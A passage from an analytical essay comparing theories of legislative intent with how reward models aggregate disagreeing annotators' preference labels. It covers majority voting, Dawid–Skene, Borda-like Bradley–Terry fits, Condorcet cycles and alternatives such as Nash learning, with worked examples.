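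The philosopher Christopher Kutz says that such members have participatory intentions. In a riot, for example, someone throws a bottle at the police hoping that others will join in, and others respond by doing so. The expectation that others are taking part can be very weak, but the people running from the rain don't have even that, because each would run to the shelter whether or not anyone else did. Tan can therefore agree with Ekins about the park and still hold that the rioters had a group intention.

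Kutz seems to treat a loose group's intention as whatever all the participants' intentions have in common. Tan objects that one unusual participant could then change the answer. The musician Dave Van Ronk joined the riots because he disliked the police, not necessarily because he was deeply committed to gay rights. If only common ground counted, his presence would have turned the riots into a protest about policing alone. By the same reasoning, if two of a hundred soldiers thought a bombing was an exercise, the division would not have intended to bomb its target. Tan proposes aggregating the participants' intentions instead, so that a few dissenters or mistaken members do not decide the result.

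The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects on different grounds. He argues that citizens must obey a statute because they owe respect to the legislature and its procedures, "not because they owe it to the majority as such". Tan answers that legislators who vote all take part in one lawmaking event, so the aggregate describes the participants in an institutional act and not an arbitrary crowd. This helps to show that the legislature has an intention, but not that anyone should defer to the majority's understanding, which Tan does not claim. Waldron's point still counts against a developer who treats annotators as authorities merely because most of them agree. As Coyne argues, their agreement would need to be backed by a fair selection and a promise to respect the outcome.

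Tan also argues against his own theory in *Legislative Intent and Agency*, written with Collins. They object that nothing in a legislature's rules makes the aggregate of its members' intentions the legislature's intention, so they see no reason to treat the aggregate as more than a statistical summary. They cite List's *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, which defines an aggregate attitude as a summary that some rule produces from individual attitudes. A generation of teenagers can have one without doing anything together or thinking of itself as a group. List adds that the main user of such a summary is whoever draws it up, which for training data would be the developer.

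Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, suggests a way to resist the contrast between a summary and an intention. Unlike a person, a group cannot give first-person testimony about what it intends, so Flanagan concludes that others can identify its intention only by applying some rule, such as majority, to its members' attitudes. If so, the use of a rule is not evidence that the group's intention is unreal. But he accepts that group intentions will then sometimes be irrational, because the rules can produce contradictions. Philosophers may be able to accept this, but a developer who wants a coherent target would still have the sceptics' problem.

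### Too many aggregates

Dworkin and Shepsle pointed out that a vote can express many different mental states. Tan accepts that any of these states gives the group a real intention if enough members share it. If many legislators passed a law to please corporate lobbyists, the legislature intended to please them. Tan thinks the institution's purposes determine which of its intentions matter for a given task. A court, for example, has reason to ask what policy legislators meant to enact, but usually not whose favour they wanted.

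He illustrates the choice with an imaginary statute from the 1960s that bans discrimination by sex, gender and race. Clear evidence shows that parliament did not expect it to protect gay people. A judge who follows the rule parliament communicated could still use it to protect them, while one who follows the applications parliament expected could not. Both intentions existed, and judges can choose between them only by taking a view about the proper roles of parliaments and courts. Similarly, annotators might accept a guideline against medical advice while most of them assume that it doesn't cover diet tips. The developer would have to decide whether the target is the rule or the annotators' understanding of its scope.

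Dworkin also worried that legislators' selfish motives are bound up with the effects they want. Tan replies that one can usually separate the two. If a legislator, to please corporate sponsors, hopes that courts will read an act narrowly, a judge can take account of the hope and ignore the motive. This is a reasonable method for courts, but it discards people's reasons, which training needs most. Ana, Bashir and Carol all intended the warm reply to win. They differed only in their reasons, and those reasons determine which reply each of them would choose for the next user.

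The result depends on the choice of rule as well as the choice of mental state. In *The Nature of Legislative Intent*, a review of Ekins's book of that name, Brand proposes a different rule. It considers only the legislators who voted for a bill and had considered the kind of case in dispute, and adopts the most common view among them. In Tan's example, suppose that all 60 legislators voted for the bill and only the 20 with a view had considered the case. Brand's rule would then produce a tie, and he accepts that legislative intent is uninformative in such cases. With one more supporter of q, his rule would select q by 11 to 10, while Tan's would still select p by 50 to 11. List holds that there is no fact about a group's aggregate attitude apart from the rule used to compute it, so on his view neither answer is the true aggregate.

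### Labels as noisy reports of one truth

Many developers who take majority votes assume that each reply has a correct label and that annotators report it with some error, so combining several reports brings them closer to the truth. They have no theory of group intention in mind. List calls this use of aggregation revelatory, because it tries to extract information scattered among many people rather than describe what a group thinks.

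The mathematical case for majority voting also goes back to Condorcet. His jury theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each voter is right with the same probability, above one half, and the voters' errors are independent, a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1.

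Suppose five annotators judge independently and are each right 70% of the time. The chance that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3², or about 31%. The chance that exactly four are right is about 36%, and the chance that all five are right is about 17%, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. But if each annotator were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right only about 32% of the time, and adding more annotators would lower that percentage.

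Suppose instead that the annotators make no mistakes but apply two different standards. In a large pool, 55% apply the first and 45% the second, and the standards conflict on a particular reply. The table compares the two situations for annotators drawn at random.

| Number of annotators | One standard, each annotator right 70% of the time: majority is right | Two standards, split 55% to 45%: majority follows the first |
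|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 55% |
| 5 | 84% | 59% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 84% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Adding annotators increases confidence that the majority is right in the first column, but in the second it increases confidence only that the more common standard will win. The minority in the second column is no more mistaken with 1,001 annotators than with one. A developer cannot tell from the size of a majority, such as the 73 annotators out of 100 who chose the warm reply, whether the others made mistakes or applied another standard.

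The majority's reliability also depends on whether annotators' errors are independent. If every annotator misjudges the same 30% of replies, perhaps because those replies are confidently worded, the majority will be wrong about that 30% however many people vote. Deference also reduces independence. The 40 legislators who follow the drafters give p a large majority, but they add no evidence that p is the right reading. So deference supports Tan's account of what a group intends, but it undermines the use of the group's vote as evidence of a fact.

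Majority voting also treats careful and careless annotators alike. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating how reliable each observer is without knowing any of the right answers. They applied it to doctors who had assessed the same patients. For annotators who mark replies as acceptable or unacceptable, the procedure runs as follows:

1. For each reply, take the share of annotators who marked it acceptable as a first estimate of the probability that it is acceptable.
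2. Treat these probabilities as provisional answers, and estimate how often each annotator marks an acceptable reply acceptable and an unacceptable one unacceptable. Estimate also what fraction of all replies are acceptable.
3. Recalculate the probabilities for each reply. For each possible answer, multiply its overall frequency by the chance that each annotator would have given the label they gave if that answer were true. Then scale the two results so that they add up to one.
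4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose step 2 finds that Ana is right 90% of the time and Bashir and Carol 60% of the time, whether or not the reply is acceptable, and that half of all replies are acceptable. Ana marks a reply acceptable and the other two mark it unacceptable. If it is acceptable, the chance of these labels is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is unacceptable, the chance is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The reply is therefore 80% likely to be acceptable, and Ana's label outweighs the other two.

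This method improves on counting if the annotators are reporting one truth. Otherwise, it can turn a narrow majority into near certainty. Suppose 20 annotators judge the same large set of replies without making mistakes, 11 by one standard and 9 by another. The standards agree on 70% of the replies and disagree on the rest, with both kinds of answer equally common throughout. At the start, the majority's answer on a disputed reply has a probability of 55%. Step 2 then estimates that the 11 are right 86.5% of the time and the 9 are right 83.5% of the time. That small gap, multiplied across all 20 labels, raises the probability to about 99.7% in step 3. In the next round, the 9 appear to be right only about 70% of the time, as would an annotator who really made mistakes on 30% of the replies.

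A developer could not tell what has happened from the estimated reliabilities alone, but could from the pattern of disagreement. Nine careless annotators would tend to make mistakes on different replies, whereas these nine disagree with the majority on exactly the same ones. Dawid and Skene's basic model assumes that annotators' errors are independent given the true answer, so errors that cluster like this are a reason to doubt that there is only one true answer.

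### Annotators who never meet

Tan's argument from deference carries over best, because people can defer to the same experts without meeting. An annotator who knows little about medicine can intend "harmful" to mean whatever the guideline's authors meant by it. But annotators must actually defer, and Ana doesn't do so merely by accepting the job if she goes on choosing the replies she likes. The authors must also have had a view on the case, and if different teams wrote the sections on safety and style, annotators may be deferring to people who disagree. When deference succeeds, the guideline's authors set the standard, and the majority's labels are useful mainly for checking which annotators have understood it.

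The argument from organisational knowledge partly applies to annotators. A guideline with examples can inform annotators who work alone, much as explanatory notes inform legislators, and the developer narrows the options by choosing which replies to show. But annotators do not hear one another's arguments, so a misreading that a colleague would have corrected in a debate may go unnoticed.

The comparison with loose groups is harder to assess. Annotators who know that others are labelling for the same project may intend to contribute to it, and that could satisfy Kutz's weak requirement. Those who think only of finishing their own queue are closer to the people running from the rain, or to Solan's crowd at a bus stop, who may all resent the late bus without holding any belief as a group. Solan's own argument does not help much either, because annotators have not usually agreed that a few of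 them will speak for the rest, though they may have accepted that the people who wrote the guideline do.

Even a loose group of annotators can have a majority view only if its members answer the same question, as the Australian senators did when they all voted on the same amendment. In data like InstructGPT's, where most comparisons had a single annotator, a developer would have to infer each annotator's standard from their separate labels and then count how many annotators hold each one.

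## What standard training computes from annotators who disagree

Standard training fits one score per reply to the pooled labels, without inferring each annotator's standard or counting how many annotators hold it. The scores rank the replies even when the annotators disagree about the ranking, so the fitting procedure acts as a voting rule. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, observe that this happens even when designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

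*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that when labels depend on hidden context, such as who the annotator is, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to them ranks replies by Borda count, which is their average rate of winning against all the others. That ranking can differ from what most annotators want.

### A majority favourite that comes second

Of the three replies to the user who cannot sleep, A is sympathetic, B is practical and C is informative. Suppose 55% of annotators rank them A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A, all consistently and without mistakes. A majority prefers A to B and A to C, so A is the Condorcet winner. The table shows how often each reply wins and its score from a Bradley–Terry fit, with B's score set to zero.

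| Reply | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 | −0.53 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 | 0 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 | −1.52 |

The reward model ranks B first, A second and C third, which is an order no annotator holds. It predicts that A beats B in 37% of comparisons, but A wins 55% of them.

To see why, suppose the developer has unlimited labels, compares every pair equally often and can give each reply any score. Write P(i, j) for the share of annotators who prefer reply i to reply j. The argument runs as follows:

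1. Each pair adds a loss of −P(i, j) log sigmoid(r_i − r_j) − P(j, i) log sigmoid(r_j − r_i).
2. If the developer raises r_i slightly, the total loss changes at a rate equal to the sum, over every other reply j, of sigmoid(r_i − r_j) − P(i, j).
3. At the best fit this rate is zero for every reply. So the wins the model predicts for a reply, added up over its opponents, equal the wins it actually has.
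4. Now count each reply as tying with itself, which adds one half to both totals. The predicted total for reply i becomes F(r_i), where F(t) is the sum of sigmoid(t − r_k) over all the replies k. F is the same function for every reply, and it rises with t. A reply therefore has a higher score than another exactly when it has more wins.

The fit predicts win rates for A of about 0.37 against B and 0.73 against C. The actual rates are 0.55 against each, so both predictions are wrong, but each pair of rates adds up to 1.10. The totals also equal the average Borda scores. With 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and last place, those averages are 1.10 for A, 1.45 for B and 0.45 for C.

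If a reply won every comparison, no finite score would fit it best. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore also cover fits with a penalty on large scores, which produce the same ranking. Their proof uses only the pooled percentages, so it holds whether the hidden context is the annotator's identity, the criterion the annotator applied or a passing mood.

B's success can reasonably be defended, since every annotator ranks it first or second, while 45% rank A last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* explains that the Borda count favours widely acceptable replies over divisive ones. Critics object that this rewards blandness. Either way, B overtakes A because of how it fares against C, a reply that nobody would choose.

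The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. Annotators who favour A could lower B's win rate by claiming to prefer C to B, and A would take the lead once slightly more than 35% of the whole pool did this. Paid annotators seldom know enough about how their labels are combined to try it. Users who rate a chatbot's answers might try it if they want to influence the chatbot, and their labels would then be poor evidence of what they wanted.

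### The opponents a reply happens to meet

Assuming that every pair is compared equally often simplifies the proof but isn't necessary. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* gives a version in which the developer's software draws the two replies independently from any distribution. A reply's Borda score is then its chance of beating a reply drawn from that distribution, with a draw of the same reply counted as a tie. In practice a language model writes the replies, so each reply is compared most often with those the model is most likely to write.

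This can change the winner without any annotator changing their mind. Against C, B does 45 percentage points better than A (100% versus 55%). Against A or B, A does 5 points better than B. The two effects balance when C makes up 10% of the draws. A gets the highest score if C is rarer than that, and B does if C is more common. A developer who filtered out weak replies like C before collecting labels could therefore reverse the order of A and B.

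Language models often write the same answer in slightly different words, and these near-copies have a similar effect. If the pool of replies contains nine versions of A, one B and one C, then C is only one draw in eleven, so A comes first. A would also come first if the pool contained nine versions of B, one A and one C. Procaccia and colleagues proposed giving less weight to replies that are close to many others, but the developer then has to decide when two replies count as close.

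The voting rule also depends on how the developer prepares the labels. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, many prominent projects replace the split on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting, treating the minority's labels as noise. The fit then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many majority contests they win. A wins two, B one and C none, so A comes first. This step changes nothing when only one annotator labels each pair, as for most of InstructGPT's comparisons, because there is no split to replace. Using one annotator per pair to save money can therefore change which voting rule the developer applies.

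The assumption that every reply can have any score is the least realistic. A real reward model computes all its scores from the same parameters, so changing one score changes others. Ge and colleagues showed that when scores are a weighted sum of fixed features, the fitted model can rank one reply below another even when every annotator prefers the first, because the parameters that best fit most of the comparisons may get that pair wrong. They did not show that this is common. In a small simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the learned scores stayed close to the Borda count.

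### Strong preferences and mixed criteria

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fit ranks replies by their average value to annotators if annotators' departures from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every reply, apart from some unusual distributions. The distributions differ when some replies divide annotators more than other replies do.

One example is a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of the users who rate its answers come from well-off families and slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. A minority needs the information badly. Mentioning the grants would benefit users more on average, but a comparison records only which answer someone prefers, so a mild preference counts as much as an urgent one.

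A better method of learning from comparisons cannot fully fix this. Suppose half the annotators gain 3 units from a reply, compared with the alternative, and the other half lose 1, for an average gain of 1. Now suppose half gain 1 and half lose 3, for an average loss of 1. The labels split evenly in both cases, so no procedure that uses only comparisons can determine which reply is better on average.

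Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested what happens when a developer mixes two criteria. They used an Anthropic dataset in which annotators had judged some pairs of replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. A model could often infer the criterion from the prompt, because people had written many of the harmlessness prompts to provoke bad behaviour, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the pairs by the opposite criterion. They then trained separate reward models and tested them on 187 pairs, each with a safe reply and a harmful one that a user had tricked a model into giving.

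| Training labels | Prefers the harmful reply | Agrees with annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, mixed | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The mixed model applies neither criterion consistently. It keeps most of the first model's ability to judge helpfulness, but it rates the harmful reply higher about seven times as often as the second model does. The experiment is artificial, because a machine wrote half the labels and the split between the criteria was even by design. But it shows that a hidden difference in what annotators were asked can affect behaviour that developers care about. The data had to be relabelled because one reward model can learn both criteria when the prompt reveals which one applies. Pooling therefore does most damage when annotators apply different standards to the same kind of prompt.

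### When no scores can match the majorities

In the 55–45 example, a different reward model that scored A 3, B 2 and C 1 would have agreed with the majority on every pair. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that when no pair is tied, such scores exist if and only if the majority preferences contain no Condorcet cycle. Scores cannot reproduce a cycle, but if there is none, the majority preferences already rank the replies and a developer can assign scores in that order. The theorem covers every way of assigning scores, including the Bradley–Terry model.

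Training may not find matching scores even when they exist. Liu and colleagues give an example much like the one above, in which two annotators rank three replies 1, 2, 3 and three annotators rank them 3, 1, 2. There is no cycle, and reply 3 beats both others, but the Bradley–Terry fit puts reply 1 first.

They also proved that, with at least three annotators, cycles become almost certain as the number of replies grows. In the simplest case, each annotator independently picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. With three annotators, any three replies still have a 12 in 216 chance, or 1 in 18, of forming a cycle, and trios with no reply in common are independent. Thirty replies contain ten such trios, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 1 − (17/18)^10, or about 44%. With 300 replies, it is above 99%.

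Real annotators do not rank replies at random, so Liu and colleagues extended the result to the Luce model, in which each reply has a positive weight. An annotator picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the remaining replies in the same way, and so on. Replies with larger weights tend to rank higher, but cycles still become almost certain if all the weights stay within fixed limits.

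Adding annotators has a different effect. In the Luce model, an annotator prefers reply i to reply j with a probability equal to i's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the Bradley–Terry formula in another form. If the weights differ and the set of replies stays the same, adding enough annotators makes the majorities follow the weights, and cycles disappear. The cycles in this version of the theorem come from chance differences among a small number of annotators, not from lasting disagreement about what a good reply is.

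Liu and colleagues can fairly answer that developers employ a limited number of annotators, while a language model can write an almost unlimited number of replies. Their other conditions are less realistic. They assume that every annotator has a strict ranking of all the replies, that annotators form these rankings independently, and that the worst reply is not hopelessly worse than the best. Annotators who have read the same guideline do not form their rankings independently. If they differed only about length, as in the earlier example, there would be no cycles however many replies the model wrote.

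Under the Luce model, it also becomes unlikely that any reply beats all the others by majority vote as the number of replies grows. This matters to a developer who wants only the best reply, and who might not be troubled by a single cycle among hundreds of mediocre ones. With three annotators, the chance that such a majority favourite exists falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of replies. The chance still approaches zero if a minority of annotators have arbitrary preferences, as long as more than half follow the model. The theorem is a good reason not to assume that a majority favourite exists among thousands of possible replies, but it does not show how often real annotators lack one.

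### Finer distinctions can expose more conflict

How much of this conflict affects a reward model depends on which replies the model distinguishes. A reward model usually turns each reply into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes the score from that, so replies with the same embedding get the same score. A richer embedding captures more of what annotators respond to, but *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that it can also make the labels harder to fit.

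They compare a reward model's loss with the lowest loss achievable by knowing the pooled percentages on every pair. The gap is exactly the sum of an embedding loss, which comes from treating different replies as the same, and an agreement cost, which comes from pooled preferences that no set of scores can reproduce. They call preferences rationalizable if some set of scores reproduces the percentages exactly through the Bradley–Terry formula. This is a stricter test than having no Condorcet cycle, and the 55–45 example fails it even though its majorities form a ranking.

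An example adapted from theirs shows how the parts trade off. Suppose two thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. If a coarse embedding gives A and C the same numbers, the model has to predict an even split between them. B ties with the merged pair, because it loses to A by the same margin as it beats C. Equal scores therefore fit everything the model can represent, so the agreement cost is zero and the whole gap is embedding loss. A richer embedding that separates all the replies removes the embedding loss. But the differences between scores must add up to zero around the circle, and matching the annotators' preferences would require them to add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08. The model still does best by giving every reply the same score, so the gap stays the same size, but all of it is now agreement cost.

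Dong and colleagues prove a more general version, assuming that each richer embedding keeps every distinction the coarser one made. They prove that lower limits on the embedding loss and the agreement cost move in opposite directions, but the loss and cost themselves could behave differently. They also measured both on simulated data and on people's preferences about jokes, types of sushi and chatbot conversations. As embeddings grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate size. Jokes and sushi are matters of taste with no guideline, so they may produce more conflict than typical training labels do.

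A reward model's good fit may mislead a developer about whether annotators share a target. The model can look free of conflict because it cannot represent the differences that annotators disagree about. Developers commonly train the embedding and the scores together, but this does not guarantee a good balance either.

### Other rules on the same labels

The language model's replies depend on both the reward model's ranking and a penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. In the idealised version of this step, the chance of each reply is proportional to its starting chance multiplied by e^(β × score), where a larger β means a weaker penalty. If the starting model writes A, B and C equally often, β = 1 gives about 33% A, 55% B and 12% C, and β = 5 gives about 93% B. The rules below are easiest to compare without the penalty, in which case standard training would produce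 B every time.

One alternative is MaxMin-RLHF, a method by Chakraborty and colleagues that maximises the satisfaction of whichever group of annotators is least satisfied. One group ranks A last and the other ranks C last, so the best single reply is B. If the model may vary its replies, and each group values its first, second and last choices at 2, 1 and 0, the best policy is to write A one third of the time and B two thirds, which gives both groups an average of 1.33. Group size does not affect the result, so it would be the same if the second group made up 5% of annotators. The developer does need to know or estimate which annotators belong to which group, and pooled labels usually omit this information.

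Nash learning from human feedback doesn't use scores. The developer trains a model to predict how often annotators would prefer one reply to another, then searches for a way of responding that no other would beat on average. For a single prompt with a fixed set of replies and no penalty, voting theorists call the solution a maximal lottery. The lottery always selects a Condorcet winner if there is one, so here the model would always write A. In the cycle with margins of two thirds, it would write each reply a third of the time.

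Liu and colleagues present Nash learning as a way to preserve minority preferences, since the model varies its replies when no reply beats all the others. In the 55–45 example, however, the minority gets its last choice every time. The model varies its replies when majority preferences form a cycle, and a large minority doesn't necessarily create one. When the model does vary its replies, the result is a set of probabilities rather than a ranking, so the model has no coherent target in the sense of a standard that puts one reply above another.

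Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that both standard training and Nash learning can ignore large groups. When annotators split almost evenly between two replies, both methods always pick the slightly more popular one, so a tiny shift in opinion can completely reverse the output. They want the chance of each reply to reflect the share of annotators who like it best. If 55% prefer reply A and 45% prefer reply B, exact proportionality would produce A 55% of the time and B 45% of the time.

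Comparisons do not always reveal those shares. Suppose half of a pool ranks the replies A, B, C and half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, and B is nobody's first choice. If half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, every pair still splits evenly, but B is the first choice of half the pool. Kim and colleagues therefore work out which shares are consistent with the labels and aim for a policy that gives every group at least some guaranteed fraction of its share. In the 55–45 example, the labels do determine the shares, because everyone prefers B to C, which rules out C as anyone's favourite, and the vote between A and B gives the shares for those two.

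| Rule | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry fit to all labels (Borda count) | B |
| Majority's choice on each pair, then the same fit (Copeland rule) | A |
| Worst-off group first, one reply only | B |
| Nash learning (maximal lottery) | A |
| Exact proportionality | A 55% of the time, B 45% |

### Whether the rule finds an intention or makes a decision

A defender of aggregated intent could say that the group had an intention all along and that some rules detect it better than others, which would make choosing a rule a matter of accuracy. They might argue that these annotators intended A to beat B, as majority rule indicates, and that the Bradley–Terry fit measured this intention badly.

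This answer is strongest when annotators share one scoring function and differ only through noise. Liu and colleagues prove that if the Bradley–Terry model describes the pooled preferences exactly and no pair is tied, standard training and Nash learning both lead to the Condorcet winner. Taking the majority's choice on each pair gives the same result. Here the developer is estimating something that existed before training, and the three methods agree because there is one ranking to find. If the methods disagree even with plentiful data, the assumption of a single scoring function is probably wrong.

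The opposite answer is that the rule sets the target instead of uncovering one. In the 55–45 example, the annotators' rankings are known and free of error, yet the rules still produce different models. Each rule follows a real feature of the pool, such as what the majority prefers or what everyone can accept, but nothing in the labels makes one of these features the group's intention. List's view that there is no fact about an aggregate attitude apart from the rule used to compute it fits this case well.

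Developers may have good reasons to prefer one rule, such as overall benefit, but those reasons have to come from elsewhere. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes work by Gölz and colleagues on how far a method can fall short of the greatest total satisfaction because comparisons hide the strength of preferences. They measured the shortfall as the best possible total divided by the total achieved. When annotators reliably choose the reply they value more, the worst-case ratio for standard training is at least about twice that for Nash learning. Nash learning's worst-case ratio is the best that any method can guarantee from one comparison per annotator. This is an argument for Nash learning as a policy, but it does not show that annotators intended a maximal lottery.

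Each answer is right about part of the example. The labels rule out C, since everyone prefers B to C and no rule in the table produces C. The choice between A and B depends on the developer. A practical way to separate what the labels determine from what the developer determines is to apply several rules to the same labels and see which results change. Results that stay the same depend little on the choice of rule, though annotators may still have had different reasons for them, as Ana, Bashir and Carol did when they all chose the warm reply.

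A developer could tell annotators in advance which rule will combine their labels, just as legislators know how their votes will be combined. If the annotators agreed to the rule, the result could more reasonably be called the group's decision, but it would still not be an intention they had when they started labeling.

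## The view that shared instructions supply the single intention

Annotators who disagree about what makes a reply good have usually all received the same guideline, so they may share an intention even before any rule combines their labels. On this view, the group intends to judge replies by the guideline. It doesn't matter that Ana prefers comfort and Bashir prefers practical steps, as long as both intend to apply the guideline. Ekins, who distinguished a legislature from picnickers running to one shelter, similarly holds that legislators share an intention about the bill in front of them, however much their private aims differ.

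### Plans that fit together

Ekins builds on Bratman's account of how people share an intention. Doerfler's *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?* (2017) describes the minimum that this and similar accounts require. Two people walk through a park together if each intends that they both walk, each knows that the other intends this, and each tries to coordinate, for example by keeping pace.

People who share an intention may still differ on the details. In Bratman's example, two people intend to go to New York together, but one plans to take the Amtrak train and the other the New Jersey local. They would normally try to make their plans compatible, perhaps by bargaining. Bratman doesn't think they need to form a group mind, because a group with a mind of its own would have a whole web of beliefs and intentions, and two travellers can share one intention without having such a web between them.

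Annotators could meet the first two conditions if each intended that the group label the dataset by the guideline and knew that the others intended this too. Coordination is harder because if Ana and Bashir work through separate queues, they cannot bargain over what "helpful" means, and somebody else has to make their judgements fit together.

Ekins extends the account to legislatures by distinguishing a standing intention from particular ones. *Who's Afraid of Legislative Intent?*, Law & Liberty's review of his 2012 book, explains that the standing intention is to consider reasoned proposals for changing the law and to vote on them under agreed procedures. Even legislators who vote against a bill share this intention, and so accept the result. Particular intentions form around proposals. When a bill passes, the legislature intends what the bill proposed, and members' own aims "are irrelevant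 to the content of the joint act".

On this account, the proposal includes more than its wording. Suppose a statute makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station, and a tired passenger nods off while waiting for a train. Ekins thinks the passenger has committed no offence, because the legislature took for granted the common-law rule that crimes require voluntary action. People who write guidelines also leave assumptions unstated. If they forbid medical advice, they may assume that a reply can still tell someone with chest pains to call an ambulance. An annotator who doesn't share that assumption may reject the reply while sincerely trying to do what the writers wanted.

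The review warns that some readers will suspect Ekins of merely stipulating that legislators intend whatever the legislature enacts. A bigger difficulty for training is that his argument concerns what the group intends, while the reward model learns from what the group's members do. A court applies the statute, so it can ignore legislators' private aims. But developers fit the reward model to the labels, not the guideline. If Ana's taste for comfort sways her in close cases, it affects the scores whatever she and the others jointly intended.

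Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model ranks replies by written principles, is closer to the legal case because the model applies the text directly. But Coyne points out that the model's understanding of the principles comes from the text it was first trained on, which may reflect independent moral thinking, a community's standards or a mixture.

### Two ships named Peerless

A shared instruction is less useful if its writers meant different things. A symposium of legal theorists considered such a case. Smith and Jones, partners in an exporting firm, sign a memo telling their employee Mary to ship textiles to Athens only on the Peerless. Two ships of that name are bound for Athens, one from Plymouth and one from Southampton. Each partner means a different ship, and Mary cannot contact either partner.

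Ekins thinks the partners have given Mary an instruction, because they jointly intend that she use "the ship Peerless", and their further intentions about which ship are private and do not count. Fish (2021) reports in *Commentary* that others disagreed. Jeffrey Goldsworthy thought the message had no coherent meaning, Gary Lawson thought Mary had received no instruction, and Walter Benn Michaels thought she had received two contradictory ones.

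Soames (2023), in *Plural Agents, Private Intentions, and Legal Interpretation*, shows how a procedure could help Mary. Suppose the office requires employees to use only ships on the current published list of licensed vessels. Each partner believes the Peerless he has in mind is on the list, but only the Southampton ship is. Both therefore intend the goods to go on the listed Peerless, and Mary can use the Southampton ship. Soames also considers a case in which Smith is new and has never heard of the list. He thinks Mary can still use the Southampton ship, because both partners intend her to do whatever she has most reason to think they want, given their memo and company procedure.

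Fish objects that Mary has stopped interpreting the memo. It still has two incompatible meanings, and she has found a sensible way to carry on. His distinction matters if somebody later treats her choice of ship as evidence of what the memo meant, though it may seem unimportant to an employer who only wants the textiles delivered. A developer makes the same kind of inference when treating labels as evidence of a common standard.

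Ekins (2021), in *Joint Action, Intended Meaning, and (Statutory) Interpretation*, describes Smith and Jones as equal partners who must both agree before their firm can act, and Mary as a subordinate whose acts count as the firm's. Annotators following a guideline are more like Mary than like the partners, so the intention that could unify their labels would belong to the people who wrote the guideline. Suppose one writer uses "harmful" for replies that could injure somebody and the other for replies that could embarrass the company. Their joint instruction to prefer the less harmful reply gives no direction where these meanings conflict. A list of worked examples could settle the matter, as the list of ships does for Mary, but only if all the annotators use it. Without one, some annotators will apply the first meaning and others the second, and the dataset won't show that they understood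 the instruction differently.

Such a conflict need not make the whole guideline incoherent. Another example from the symposium was a statute that taxed imported fruit but not vegetables. Two equal groups of supporters passed it, one believing that "fruit" included tomatoes and the other that it did not. Goldsworthy concluded that the statute had no coherent meaning for tomatoes, but that a judge should not strike it down, because the problem affected only a tiny number of products. A guideline may similarly give one clear standard for most replies and none for a few. The proportion will depend on which replies the developer asks annotators to compare.

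### Members who would rather not take part

Ekins's account requires every legislator to share the standing intention, including those who dislike how the legislature works. In recent work, Bratman allows for "alienated" legislators, who go along with a voting procedure for their salary or out of a sense of fair play. If enough other members believe in the procedure, its results can guide later thought and action much as a person's intentions do, so Bratman counts them as the legislature's intentions.

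In *Collective Mental Action* (2025), Flanagan raised two objections. First, constitutions generally don't specify who controls the voting agenda. A legislator who likes the existing law could refuse to accept any procedure that might change it, without breaking any duty or giving anyone grounds to stop her salary. If laws depended on her acceptance, she would have a veto. Second, Bratman treats an intention as a plan that continuing attitudes sustain. An election may replace a majority that wanted one party's leader to control the agenda with a majority that wants another's, yet nobody doubts that the old statutes remain in force.

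Flanagan therefore suggests a revised account, in which a constitution gives lawmaking power to the whole assembly and members accept, simply by joining, a duty to operate whatever procedure the majority prefers. Using that procedure produces a collective "will" rather than an intention. Forming a will is a mental act that, like forgiving someone, is complete once done and doesn't require a continuing plan. An official records the result, and the law stands until the legislature changes it. Tan (2021), in *Uncommon Legislative Attitudes*, had also argued against relying on attitudes that all members share, and held that a theory of legislative intent needs genuine aggregation.

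Many annotators are probably alienated in Bratman's sense, since they do the work for pay. But they don't have the veto that worries Flanagan, because an employer can stop giving work to someone who ignores the guideline. Annotators also don't usually choose the procedure by majority, so his majority rule rarely applies.

His point about time carries over better. Annotators leave and developers rewrite guidelines, but the old labels may stay in the dataset. One could treat each batch of labels like an old statute, as a completed act under the guideline then in force. But unlike a legislature, which can repeal an old statute, a developer who pools labels without recording which version of the guideline each one followed leaves every version in force at once. Calling this a collective will doesn't make the versions agree. Flanagan deliberately asks for less rationality from a group than from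 a person, so a group could have a will in his sense and still lack a coherent target.

### Who has the authority to decide

Doerfler accepts that groups can have intentions but denies that Congress has many of them. He thinks the long argument over adding up legislators' preferences is beside the point. A company can intend to settle a lawsuit that most of its members have never heard of, because they share an intention to leave legal strategy to the company's general counsel. Adding up the members' views on the lawsuit would not reveal the company's intention.

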